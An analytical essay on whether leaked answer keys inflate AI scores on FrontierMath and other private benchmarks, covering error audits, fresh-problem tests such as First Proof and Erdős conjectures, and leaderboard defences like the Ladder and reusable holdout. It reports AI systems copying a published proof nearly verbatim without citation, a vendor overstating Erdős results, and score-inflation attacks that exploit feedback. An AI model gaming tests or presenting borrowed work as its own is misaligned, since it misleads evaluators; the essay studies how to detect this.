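The comparison would probably also miss selection on the test. Suppose OpenAI tested ten equally good versions of a model on the 237 shared problems and chose the one with the highest score. That would inflate the shared score by about 5 points without changing the held-out score. Even with a hundred versions, the inflation would be about 8 points, well below the 21-point difference that the comparison can reliably detect.

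The split scores are better evidence against crude memorisation, and Epoch's 32 runs of GPT-5 are better still. GPT-5 solved 134 of the 290 problems at least once and failed the other 156 every time. At most 53 of those failures were held-out problems, so OpenAI held the solutions to at least 103 of them. A model that had memorised a short final answer should produce it at least once in 32 attempts, so GPT-5 can't have memorised more than 57% of the answers OpenAI held. It had probably memorised far fewer, since it must have solved many of the 134 by doing the mathematics.

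Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none. These results concern a model from 2025, and OpenAI has since built many others.

### Using other developers' models as a control

A better design would put models from other companies through the same split. Anthropic, Google and xAI don't have the solutions, so any difference between their scores on the two groups must come from something else, such as difficulty or errors in the key. For an OpenAI model A and another developer's model B, the effect of access would be

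(A's shared score − A's held-out score) − (B's shared score − B's held-out score).

In Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 30 points lower on the problems shared with OpenAI than on those OpenAI does not hold. If a Claude model of similar strength also scored 30 points lower on the shared problems, access would appear to have made no difference. If the Claude model scored 45 points lower on them, GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the shared problems would be 15 points higher than expected from their difficulty. The method relies on the assumption that a difference in difficulty affects both models equally, which is most reasonable for models with similar total scores and similar strengths across mathematics.

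The comparison would also be somewhat more precise if the models tend to solve the same problems. Epoch AI found considerable overlap in October 2025, when it sorted its past runs into six groups. Of the 290 problems, 165 had been solved in at least one run, and 140 of those had been solved by two or more groups. Epoch concluded that even models from different developers have similar skills. But half of the groups contained only OpenAI models, so the overlap between companies may be smaller than these figures suggest. If two models agreed on 80% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, the comparison could reliably detect an effect of about 19 points. If they agreed on 90%, it could detect an effect of about 13 points.

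Epoch has the data to compare these scores for other developers' models, but it has published split scores only for OpenAI's. It must have recorded which model solved which problem in order to count the overlaps, and by October 2025 its records already included 52 runs of models from various developers. Its downloadable results don't seem to include the split scores either. LLM Reference, a site that collects model scores, cites rows from the Tier 4 file, and each row gives one model's score at one setting. For v2, Epoch has published only total scores.

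For the basic comparison, Epoch would need to publish only two totals per model, one for each group of problems. These would reveal almost nothing about any single problem.

### Errors in two fifths of the problems

All the published split scores come from a dataset with far more errors than Epoch had thought. When Epoch launched FrontierMath, a second review of a random sample found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. In October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate.

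Models' answers had already exposed some of the mistakes. In one case, the statement of a public sample problem contained an error. Several models had solved the problem as stated, giving 281718171540, but were marked wrong because the key contained the answer to the problem its author had intended. In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found a fault in the grading of one Tier 4 problem and in the statement of another.

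On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. A month later it released v2, which corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) were corrected or removed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". According to abvx's newsletter commentary *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, many were lost signs, off-by-one errors or mistakes in copying correct mathematics into the checking code.

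In 2024, Epoch described its estimated error rate of 1 in 20 as comparable to those of other major benchmarks such as ImageNet. The audit found a rate of 42%, more than eight times that estimate. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, repeats Epoch's comparison but applies it to the 42%.

Scores rose for all models, and Epoch reports that the rankings stayed similar. According to Digital Applied, Google's AI co-mathematician went from 48% to 75.6% on Tier 4, and GPT-5.5 went from 35.4% to 72.5%. Digital Applied attributes GPT-5.5's rise mostly to the corrections.

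The audit alone could only just account for the rise in GPT-5.5's score. The old score is 17 of 48 problems, and the new one matches 29 of 40, which suggests that one of the 41 private problems went unscored. Epoch had corrected at most 12 of the 41. For the audit to explain the whole increase from 17 to 29, GPT-5.5 would have had to fail all 12 before the correction, solve all 12 afterwards and still solve every problem it had solved before. Some of the rise probably came from luck or differences between the two test runs, but the corrections must account for much of it, and that part does not reflect progress in mathematics.

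The audit also changes the meaning of older scores, because many problems that looked too hard for AI were in fact flawed. By October 2025, 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once by some model, and Epoch guessed that further runs of the same models would raise this to at most 70%. The audit left 172 of the 300 problems in those tiers unchanged, which is also 57%. The match is partly a coincidence, because models had presumably solved some of the flawed problems too.

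The errors could even have produced the 10-point gap in GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on Tiers 1–3. Suppose it solved 80% of the sound problems and got credit for 10% of the flawed ones, for a total of 50%. The held-out group would then score 10 points lower if its share of flawed problems was about 15 percentage points higher. Errors could also explain the reversed gap in Tier 4 if the shared problems there had more of them. Epoch could check both explanations by counting the corrected and removed problems in each group.

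### The old answer key as a test for memorisation

Wrong answers in a private key can help detect a leak, as they can in Humanity's Last Exam. A model that had memorised the v1 key would have received credit for repeating the key's mistakes and lost that credit when Epoch corrected them. OpenAI's models would then have fallen behind other developers' models on v2. The similar rankings are therefore evidence against large-scale memorisation, although scores can change by several points without changing the ranking.

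Epoch could run a much sharper version of this test on its stored results. For each problem where the correction changed only the answer, it could count how often OpenAI's models and other developers' models had submitted the old, wrong answer. Wrong answers that follow from a natural mistake would appear in every developer's results. But if OpenAI's models matched the old errors far more often than other models did, and only on the shared problems, that would be hard to explain without access to the answer key. This test doesn't require the shared and held-out problems to be equally difficult, and it needs no new runs, so Epoch would send nothing more to the developers.

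### Which models read the answer key

The audit may have exposed the solutions that Epoch was withholding. Epoch's announcements don't identify the AI models used in the audit. abvx writes, without giving a source, that GPT-5.5 "reportedly" helped find many of the errors.

The risk depends on what the reviewing model received. Epoch could have let models attempt the problems, compared their answers with the reference answers on its own machines, and sent the disagreements to human reviewers. The developers would then have received only the problem statements, as in any other test. But a model can find errors more efficiently if it reads the statement, the reference answer and the worked solution together. If Epoch gave all three to GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's API, OpenAI's servers received the 53 withheld solutions from Tiers 1–3 and all the withheld material from Tier 4.

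OpenAI's terms would still have barred it from training on this material, and zero data retention would have limited how long OpenAI kept it. Epoch could also have used an open model on machines outside the developers' control. It had done so before, when it tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through the hosting company Fireworks "for data security". Epoch could resolve the question by saying which models it used, what material it gave them and which data settings applied.

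Until it does, some doubt remains about whether the held-out solutions stayed unseen after the spring of 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro's split scores are unaffected, because Epoch published them before the audit. Split scores for a newer OpenAI model would be harder to interpret, since OpenAI might have received both groups of solutions by then.

The release of v2 further exposed the problems to developers through ordinary testing. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces posts in which Epoch said it had added v2 scores for a selection of older models, including recent versions of Claude Opus. Those models had to attempt the new wording of any problem whose statement Epoch had changed. A developer that kept both versions could compare them and see what Epoch had corrected.

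### High scores without the solutions

Even without split scores, the results of other developers show what models can achieve without OpenAI's access. These are the v2 scores from June 2026, as Digital Applied gives them from Epoch's newsletter and a secondary leaderboard:

| Model | Developer | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 88% | 78% |
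| AI co-mathematician | Google | not given | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | not given | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | not given | 56% |

Anthropic's model tied with OpenAI's best on Tiers 1–3 and solved four more of the 41 private problems in Tier 4, though that lead could be luck. Google's system, which scored 48% on v1 without the usual limits on computing, came close to GPT-5.5 Pro. A developer clearly doesn't need the solutions to reach these scores.

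This makes it much less likely that the overall rise in FrontierMath scores comes from OpenAI's special access. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's own scores, because a somewhat weaker model with help from the solutions could tie with a stronger one that had none. Anthropic and Google are also a control only for access to the solutions, since Epoch had sent both companies the problem statements when it tested their models. A control for access to the statements would have to be an open model that Epoch had run only on independent machines, as it did with DeepSeek-V3.2.

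### A score of 98%

Later in 2026, OpenAI released a model that solved nearly all of Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on v2, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, and states that the model "saturates" the test. In the same table, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 both scored 87.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%. These are each model's best scores at any effort setting, so selection may have raised them somewhat.

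OpenAI's lead extends beyond the benchmark it funded. GPT-6 Astra scores 65% on Terminal-Bench Science, compared with 53% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scores 57%, behind Fable 5.1 at 65%. OpenAI chose which tests to put in the table, but the large gain on another scientific test makes it less likely that access to FrontierMath's solutions explains the rise in its FrontierMath score.

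Comparing the two groups of problems can no longer help settle the matter in Tier 4, because GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem. Between 13 and 20 of the 41 private problems are probably still held out. Even if the failed problem was one of these, chance alone would put it there between 32% and 49% of the time, so the difference between the groups would not be statistically significant.

Scores on Tiers 1–3 are also close to being too high for this comparison to detect leaked answers. If a model can solve 87% of the held-out problems, knowing every answer to the shared problems would raise its score on them by at most 13 points, but the comparison needs a gap of 14 or 15 points to detect a difference reliably. Problems that nobody has solved leave more room for improvement and have no answer key to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2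 of 68 such problems and that four other leading models solved none.

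## Checking the gains on fresh and unsolved problems

A leak can raise a model's score only on the problems that leaked. If leaks produced much of the rise on FrontierMath, the same models should do worse on equally hard problems that no developer has received. The best check would be a second FrontierMath, written to the same standard and used as soon as it was finished. The closest substitutes are First Proof, whose problems mathematicians have solved but not published, and two newer benchmarks from Epoch AI, whose problems nobody had solved when Epoch chose them. These tests differ from FrontierMath in difficulty and format, so a low score on them is hard to interpret, but a correct solution can't have come from a leaked answer key.

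### First Proof: unpublished research problems

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians began First Proof as an informal experiment. They published ten problems from their own research and released the proofs a week later. Each proof was at most five pages long and had never been online before. This first batch produced no reliable score. Anyone could take part, and nobody formally graded the results. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to check and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much mathematicians had helped. OpenAI said that for some problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts to present.

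*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers ran the second batch themselves. Contributors supplied problems with complete, unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026, and not to discuss the problems with an AI system except under zero data retention. Between 28 May and 1 June, First Proof ran four AI systems on cloud machines it controlled, which called the models through their APIs. Each system had one attempt at the ten problems, with at most 24 hours and no human help.

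Thirty experts then graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. One system produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault. Each solution was read by at least two experts and passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. On 10 June the organisers published the problems, all the solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs.

First Proof did expose its problems before the test. In late April, it tried them on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to weed out the easy ones, and those models solved none of the ten problems used in the test. It ran these trials with zero data retention through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many developers' models, and left out GPT-5.5 Pro because that model wasn't available on those terms. The test followed about four weeks later and included only models already available to the public.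 A developer that broke its promise not to retain the problems would therefore have had very little time to train on them and release the resulting model. Some FrontierMath problems, by contrast, have been on developers' servers for about two years.

The third batch, which First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes, followed much the same procedure. First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October:

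| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of test | February 2026 | 28 May–1 June 2026 | 2–5 October 2026 |
| Longest human proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| OpenAI model on its own | Not graded | GPT-5.5 Pro: 5 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra: 7 of 10 |
| Best system | Not graded | ProofCouncil: 7 of 10 | ProofCouncil: 9 of 10 |
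| Open-weight system | Not graded | None entered | Humanize: 0 of 10 |

The scores for the second batch follow from First Proof's statement that both entrants gained two problems in October. They depend somewhat on what the referees counted as solved. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best result in that batch at "six or seven" problems.

ProofCouncil is a harness, software that calls AI models many times and checks their work. In October it combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its ten solutions cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. Every problem in the third batch had a correct solution from at least one system.

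Anthropic and OpenAI have both donated money to First Proof and had systems in the third batch. The organisers disclosed the donations, and outsiders can check the grading because all the solutions and referees' reports are public.

### What ten problems can establish

GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems, so its true success rate on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Its gain over GPT-5.5 Pro could also easily be luck, since two equally good models tested on equally hard batches would differ by two or more problems about half the time. Reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 70% would take about 90 problems in each batch.

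On FrontierMath's Tier 4, the same two models went from 78% to 98%. Their scores on First Proof rose by the same amount, which is consistent with a real gain in ability. But the First Proof result could easily have been the same if half of the Tier 4 gain had come from leaks.

First Proof is much better evidence against the cruder suspicion that the models have little mathematical ability beyond what they memorised. A model that had only memorised FrontierMath's numerical answers couldn't write complete proofs of unpublished theorems. In the second batch, one system solved a problem on stochastic partial differential equations, which describe systems with random disturbances, using an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on one problem in metric geometry.

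Humanize, the open-weight entrant, ran on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and made major errors in every solution. The gap between it and GPT-6 Astra is too large to be plausibly due to chance (p ≈ 0.003). Reviewers generally found Humanize less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, although Moonshot released K3 in the summer of 2026. On this evidence, K3 was at least six months behind when it came out, more than the roughly four-month lag Epoch measured across general benchmarks in May. Training on public tests would produce this pattern. But the result comes from one harness, and open models may be weaker at long proofs than at general benchmarks.

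### Problems with no known answer

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a separate benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Its problems have resisted serious attempts by mathematicians, but a program can check any proposed solution. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check such a grid in moments by comparing its rows.

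Epoch retires a problem once anyone solves it, so it doesn't give models percentage scores. It also estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so even a perfect model would fail some of them.

The successes so far are real discoveries, but they don't always show what a model can do alone. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which three people and Claude had found together. That month it credited people with another solution because the authors couldn't separate their ideas from the AI's. In September it added a "human + AI" label for such cases. The first problem AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper, according to an Epoch announcement that Human Progress quotes. Epoch later removed that problem because it no longer considered it notable enough.

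OpenAI has special access to this benchmark too. Epoch sells the checking programs to anyone, but OpenAI is the only company that has bought them, so it can test as many attempts as it likes. This matters less than its access to FrontierMath's solutions, because the checking programs contain no answers to copy, and a correct solution is new mathematics however many attempts it took.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on open conjectures without human help. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he thought especially interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a computer checks every step. It has one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It can't use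 the internet, but it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another, for a score of 3%. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) all scored 0%. Two successes against none could be luck (p ≈ 0.5), so this run doesn't show that Astra is better than the others.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, most with larger budgets, which brought its total to five solved conjectures at a cost of over $220,000. One of the five, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Erdős conjectured a limit on how tightly such a set can be packed, and Astra proved that tighter sets exist.

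These problems can be public because there is no solution to leak until somebody finds one. However, a developer could solve a conjecture privately at great expense and train its next model on the proof, which the model could then reproduce within Epoch's budget.

Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. On first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six solutions to problem 74 and three among the four to problem 126. This variety suggests that Astra's consistent success wasn't recall, since a model that had memorised one proof would probably have repeated it. The attempts took between 5 and 19 hours, which also points away from recall, although some of that time went into writing the proofs in Lean.

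By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page. Future models may train on these solutions, so Epoch can compare models only on conjectures that were still open when the models' training data ended. For a model that had seen all 17 solutions, 51 conjectures would remain.

### OpenAI's 372 results

Many of the 17 solutions came from a single release on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an internal model produced the results, using on average the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time for each. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) counts results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 (about 234 problems) and settled special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of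 the results, and OpenAI has withdrawn three results.

A common objection to announcements like this one is that AI companies report their successes but not their failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao made this complaint. OpenAI answered it this time by giving the number of problems attempted. But it published the prompts for only ten results, which makes it hard to judge how much human guidance the others involved.

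The 9% can't be compared directly with Astra's 3% on the Erdős conjectures. Bloom chose his 68 conjectures partly for their difficulty. A model also needed a complete Lean proof to earn credit on them, and most of OpenAI's results came without one. The internal model was a different system from the Astra that Epoch tested, so its results aren't a direct check on Astra's FrontierMath score.

### Why low rates do not show inflated scores

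GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of Tier 4 but only 3% of the Erdős conjectures. A leak could explain the gap, but so could the greater difficulty of the conjectures. Whoever wrote each FrontierMath problem knew how to solve it, whereas specialists have tried and failed for decades to settle many of Bloom's conjectures. A mathematician who could solve all of Tier 4 would not expect to settle a famous conjecture within three days.

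Writing a proof in Lean adds another obstacle, because a model could find a correct argument and still run out of money before finishing the Lean version. Epoch AI notes that when an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that the Lean library did not yet contain.

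Anthropic's results support difficulty as the explanation for the drop. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and 0% on the Erdős conjectures, so a model's score can drop sharply even when its developer doesn't have the access to FrontierMath's solutions that OpenAI has.

Successes on open problems don't show whether leaks inflated scores on private sets either. Astra could have solved the same two Erdős conjectures even if its true ability on Tier 4 were 85% and leaks had added the other 13 points. Measuring any inflation would require fresh problems as hard as Tier 4, and many more than First Proof has used so far.

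### Solutions already in the literature

Even if no developer has received a problem, a published paper can still contain its solution or the key step. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had in fact found solutions in papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, whose website had listed the problems as open (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".

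Adamczewski and Bloom explain that Tao describes a spectrum of such contamination. At one end, the full solution is in the literature and the model reproduces it. Towards the other end, the model applies or recombines known techniques, as much mathematical research does. It is often hard to tell where a solution falls on this spectrum.

One problem from First Proof's second batch was only partly new, because its author had already published a proof of a similar theorem. Three AI systems solved the problem, all by adapting that proof. Several of the solutions followed the earlier paper's wording, in places line by line, and kept its terminology and labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they would have considered this plagiarism if a human had done it. The organisers had tried to screen out such cases and discarded two other candidate problems because the literature already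 contained most of the solution to each.

Before any model had solved one of its open problems, Epoch AI explained how it would treat this kind of help. It would regard a solution as much weaker evidence of progress if an existing result had already supplied most of the solution, but would add no such caveat if the model had adapted known results in new ways.

Keeping a test private doesn't stop a model from using helpful text in a published paper. Comparing results on private and fresh problems can't reveal this either, since the literature may help with both. Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. A mathematician who needs a theorem may be glad to have a forgotten proof of it, but finding that proof is little evidence of whether the model could have proved the theorem itself.

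### Do private tests last longer?

If leaks and memorisation were the main reason that benchmarks stop being useful, private ones should last longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested this on 60 text benchmarks, including FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, for the machine-learning conference ICML. They measured saturation by how closely the top five models cluster. If s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the estimated standard error of the difference, the index is

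S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

An index near 1 means that the test doesn't separate the leading models. On MATH-500, the top five were within 1 point of each other and the standard error was 3.4 points, so the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the range was 11.4 points and the standard error was 9.3, so the index was 0.22. These standard errors are large because the researchers replaced the number of questions in the formula with its square root, to keep the biggest benchmarks from dominating the results. The 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam therefore count as 50.

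By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study, calls the idea that private test sets protect against saturation a myth in its slides on the work.

That conclusion is too strong for the data, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that would have been weak evidence that privacy helps, because there would be a 7% chance of that result if private benchmarks saturated at the same rate as the rest, about 48%.

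If private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones, there are two plausible explanations. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that secrecy loses its value once developers know what kind of question a test contains. A developer could then write thousands of similar questions and train on them without seeing the private ones. The other explanation is that models are becoming more capable in general, which raises scores on both public and private tests. First Proof's results fit the second explanation somewhat better, since its problems come from many fields and follow no common template, but general training on research mathematics would also help with such problems.

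LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly replace its questions to limit contamination, also had an index of 0.99, with top scores of only about 79%. Leading models' scores can evidently cluster for reasons other than leaks. The index would also be unreliable for detecting a leak to one developer, because if the leak lifted that developer's model well above its rivals, the spread among the top five would grow and the benchmark would look less saturated.

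## Limiting how often a private set is used and what it gives away

An evaluator that has to send its problems to developers can still decide how often and to whom to send them, and how much to publish about the results. Such rules need no special hardware, but most use up problems or make the scores less precise.

### Counting only a developer's first encounter

Scale AI set the strictest rule when it launched its SEAL leaderboards, which rank models on unpublished prompts. Models were eligible only the first time their developer had any model tested on those prompts (Scale, 2024). A first score can't reflect training on logged prompts, because the developer hadn't received them before. Training on them afterwards has little effect on the rankings, since the developer's later models aren't eligible. The one exception was that Scale could add a later model after a major launch if it thought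 the risk of overfitting was low, but it would grey out the entry and note the risk.

The rule still appears on Scale Labs, the company's current leaderboard site, but without the exception. Yet the site's leaderboard for the task of writing software tests includes Anthropic's Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and marks only Fable 5.1 as new. Scale may have used fresh prompts for Fable 5.1, or the prompts may be public, as some of its datasets are. If neither is true, Scale is not applying its rule strictly.

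A strict version of the rule would give each developer only one score per set, so the leaderboard couldn't show progress from one model to the next, which is what most people want to learn from FrontierMath. It would also have shut OpenAI, Google and Anthropic out of the original private set of Humanity's Last Exam before its release, because the organisers had used those companies' models to filter the questions. Scale gives no figures on how much later scores would be inflated without the rule.

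### ARC Prize's semi-private set

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, divides its tasks by who may receive them. Anyone can download the public tasks. The semi-private set goes to commercial developers through their APIs, under zero data retention. The private set is for the ARC Prize competition, and only a few trusted parties have access to it. In its current testing policy, ARC Prize concedes "the possibility of limited leakage over time" from the semi-private set, which is why it is called semi-private.

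ARC Prize's policy limits that leakage in several ways. ARC Prize runs the test once instead of averaging several runs, although it often repeats the test at different reasoning levels. It switches off web search and tells developers not to use the test as a development tool. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. For its main leaderboard, it accepts commercial APIs only from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, reasoning that a company with that much business has to build models that are good at more than benchmarks.

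This keeps the private set away from commercial APIs, but the strongest closed models never get a score on it. For those models, ARC Prize has to watch for leaks of the semi-private set, so it tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of a leak. That makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier and a leak would raise the semi-private score towards the public one. In ARC-AGI-3 the public tasks are harder, so the semi-private score is already higher and a leak would widen the gap. Even without a leak, the gap shrinks as both scores approach 100%.

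When ARC Prize verifies an outside submission, the two scores must agree within 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. A fairly large leak could go undetected within the 15-point margin. Epoch AI couldn't run even this check on FrontierMath, because it has only twelve public problems.

### Tranches and sets used once

ARC Prize releases problems in tranches through yearly versions. Sculley and colleagues describe how LiveBench instead adds questions from recent sources and holds back the newest ones, so that part of the test is always unpublished. The older questions can then be made public, which lets outsiders check them.

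The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam have begun to use up their private questions. On 17 September 2026 they released a version of HLE-Rolling that replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. Scale AI's leaderboard page for the exam still gives no scores on the private questions. If the organisers picked the hardest private questions to release, the remaining ones are now easier on average, and comparing public and private scores would be even less reliable than before.

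Dividing a private set into tranches makes each score less precise. Suppose Epoch had divided the 285 private problems of Tiers 1–3 into five random tranches of 57 and used one each year. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of each score would be 6.6 points instead of 3.0. A model would have to beat the previous year's score by about 26 points for the difference to show up reliably. Epoch could make the comparison more precise by also testing last year's model on the new tranche, so that both models attempt the same problems. It's too late to divide the existing problems this way, because developers have already received them.

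At the extreme, the evaluator uses a set once and then publishes it, as First Proof does with its batches. Sculley and colleagues favour this approach and recommend creating the test after the models are final. The organisers of the Konwinski Prize, a software bug-fixing competition, froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on bug reports that had appeared in the meantime. But new bug reports appear every day, whereas evaluators have to pay specialists for research-level mathematics problems. Using a set only once also means that nobody can repeat the measurement on later models. Sculley and colleagues accept this loss because they value robustness above reproducibility.

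### How scores leak information

ARC Prize's private set lost some of its secrecy even though it never went through a commercial API. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) says that the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and that they acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

A score reveals some information about the correct answers. Suppose a developer has stored its model's answers from two runs on Tier 4, and the answers differ on only one problem. If Epoch publishes 29 correct answers for the first run and 30 for the second, the developer knows that the second answer to that problem is right. Real runs differ on many problems, so one pair of scores reveals much less, but the information accumulates over repeated runs. Zero data retention helps here too, since a developer without the submitted answers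 can't match them to the scores. A developer can also exploit scores without analysing any answers, by selecting the model versions that score best on the test.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses only reported scores to inflate a result on a test with yes-or-no answers. An attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above half, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. The combined answers score well above half on that test, but the method does no better than chance on new questions. The attack fails on FrontierMath in this form because random guesses at an answer such as a twelve-digit number would all be wrong. It could work if a developer had two plausible answers to each problem and chose between them at random.

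### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it clearly beats the participant's previous best. The evaluator chooses a step size. If a new version beats the last published score by more than one step, the evaluator publishes its score, rounded to the nearest step. If not, it repeats the old score. With 100 private problems and a step of 5 points, six versions of a model might fare as follows:

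| Version | Actual score | Score needed for an update | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | Any | 40% |
| 2 | 44% | Above 45% | 40% |
| 3 | 38% | Above 45% | 40% |
| 4 | 47% | Above 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 50% | Above 50% | 45% |
| 6 | 52% | Above 50% | 50% |

Version 2 scored six points higher than version 3, but the developer can't see this, so it can't build on a difference that may be luck. The published score can rise at most 20 times, however many versions the developer submits. When an evaluator publishes exact scores, the worst possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Under the Ladder, it grows far more slowly, with the cube root of the logarithm of that number.

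Blum and Hardt ran their own attack against a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. The attack badly distorted the exact scores but had little effect on the Ladder. They also used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, and only a few places in the top ten changed. That competition had seen little overfitting to begin with, so this second test shows mainly that the Ladder does little harm.

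FrontierMath is too small for the method's guarantee to mean much. After t submissions on n problems with step η, the probability that the published best is wrong by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1).

By this formula, an evaluator would need more than 3,000 problems to be 95% sure that the error stays within 20 points after ten submissions, even with the best choice of step. FrontierMath has 326 private problems. The formula covers every possible strategy and is loose for so few submissions, but chance is also a problem. A Tier 4 score has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so a step large enough to screen out luck would also hide most real improvements. Blum and Hardt offer a variant that automatically sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new version and the best one so far, but that step is still large on a small test.

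A participant can also get around the Ladder by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer could do something similar by having partners submit systems built on its model.

### The reusable holdout and tests with several scores

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes another way to limit feedback. The developer measures its model on data it already has, and the evaluator checks that result against the private set. If the two results are close, the evaluator tells the developer only that they agree. If they aren't, the evaluator returns the private-set result with random noise added, so that no single private problem has much influence on the reported figure. The number of safe checks grows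 exponentially with the size of the private set, as long as the results disagree only a limited number of times.

Humanity's Last Exam has both a public and a private set, so its organisers could announce whether a model's private score lay within, say, five points of its public score, without giving the private score itself. That would be more than they publish now, and it would reveal very little about the private questions. For a fair comparison, the two sets would have to be equally difficult and equally free of errors, which nobody outside the organisation can currently confirm. FrontierMath has only twelve public problems, which are too few for this comparison.

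Both methods become weaker when a benchmark reports several scores. If an evaluator lists algebra, geometry and number theory separately, a version that scores best on any one of them, or on any weighted mix, gives the developer new information. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten such categories each. For each prompt, their program randomly chose one of two existing models to respond, and it then combined the most successful choices.

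When the evaluator revealed only new overall records, the attack produced a false winner in 49% of trials, meaning a version that ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. This rose to 95% when the evaluator revealed the category scores of every version that no earlier one had beaten in every category. But the attack needed 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. No developer gets that many official FrontierMath scores, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. OpenAI could run that many tests on its own copy of the problems, because rules about published scores don't apply there.

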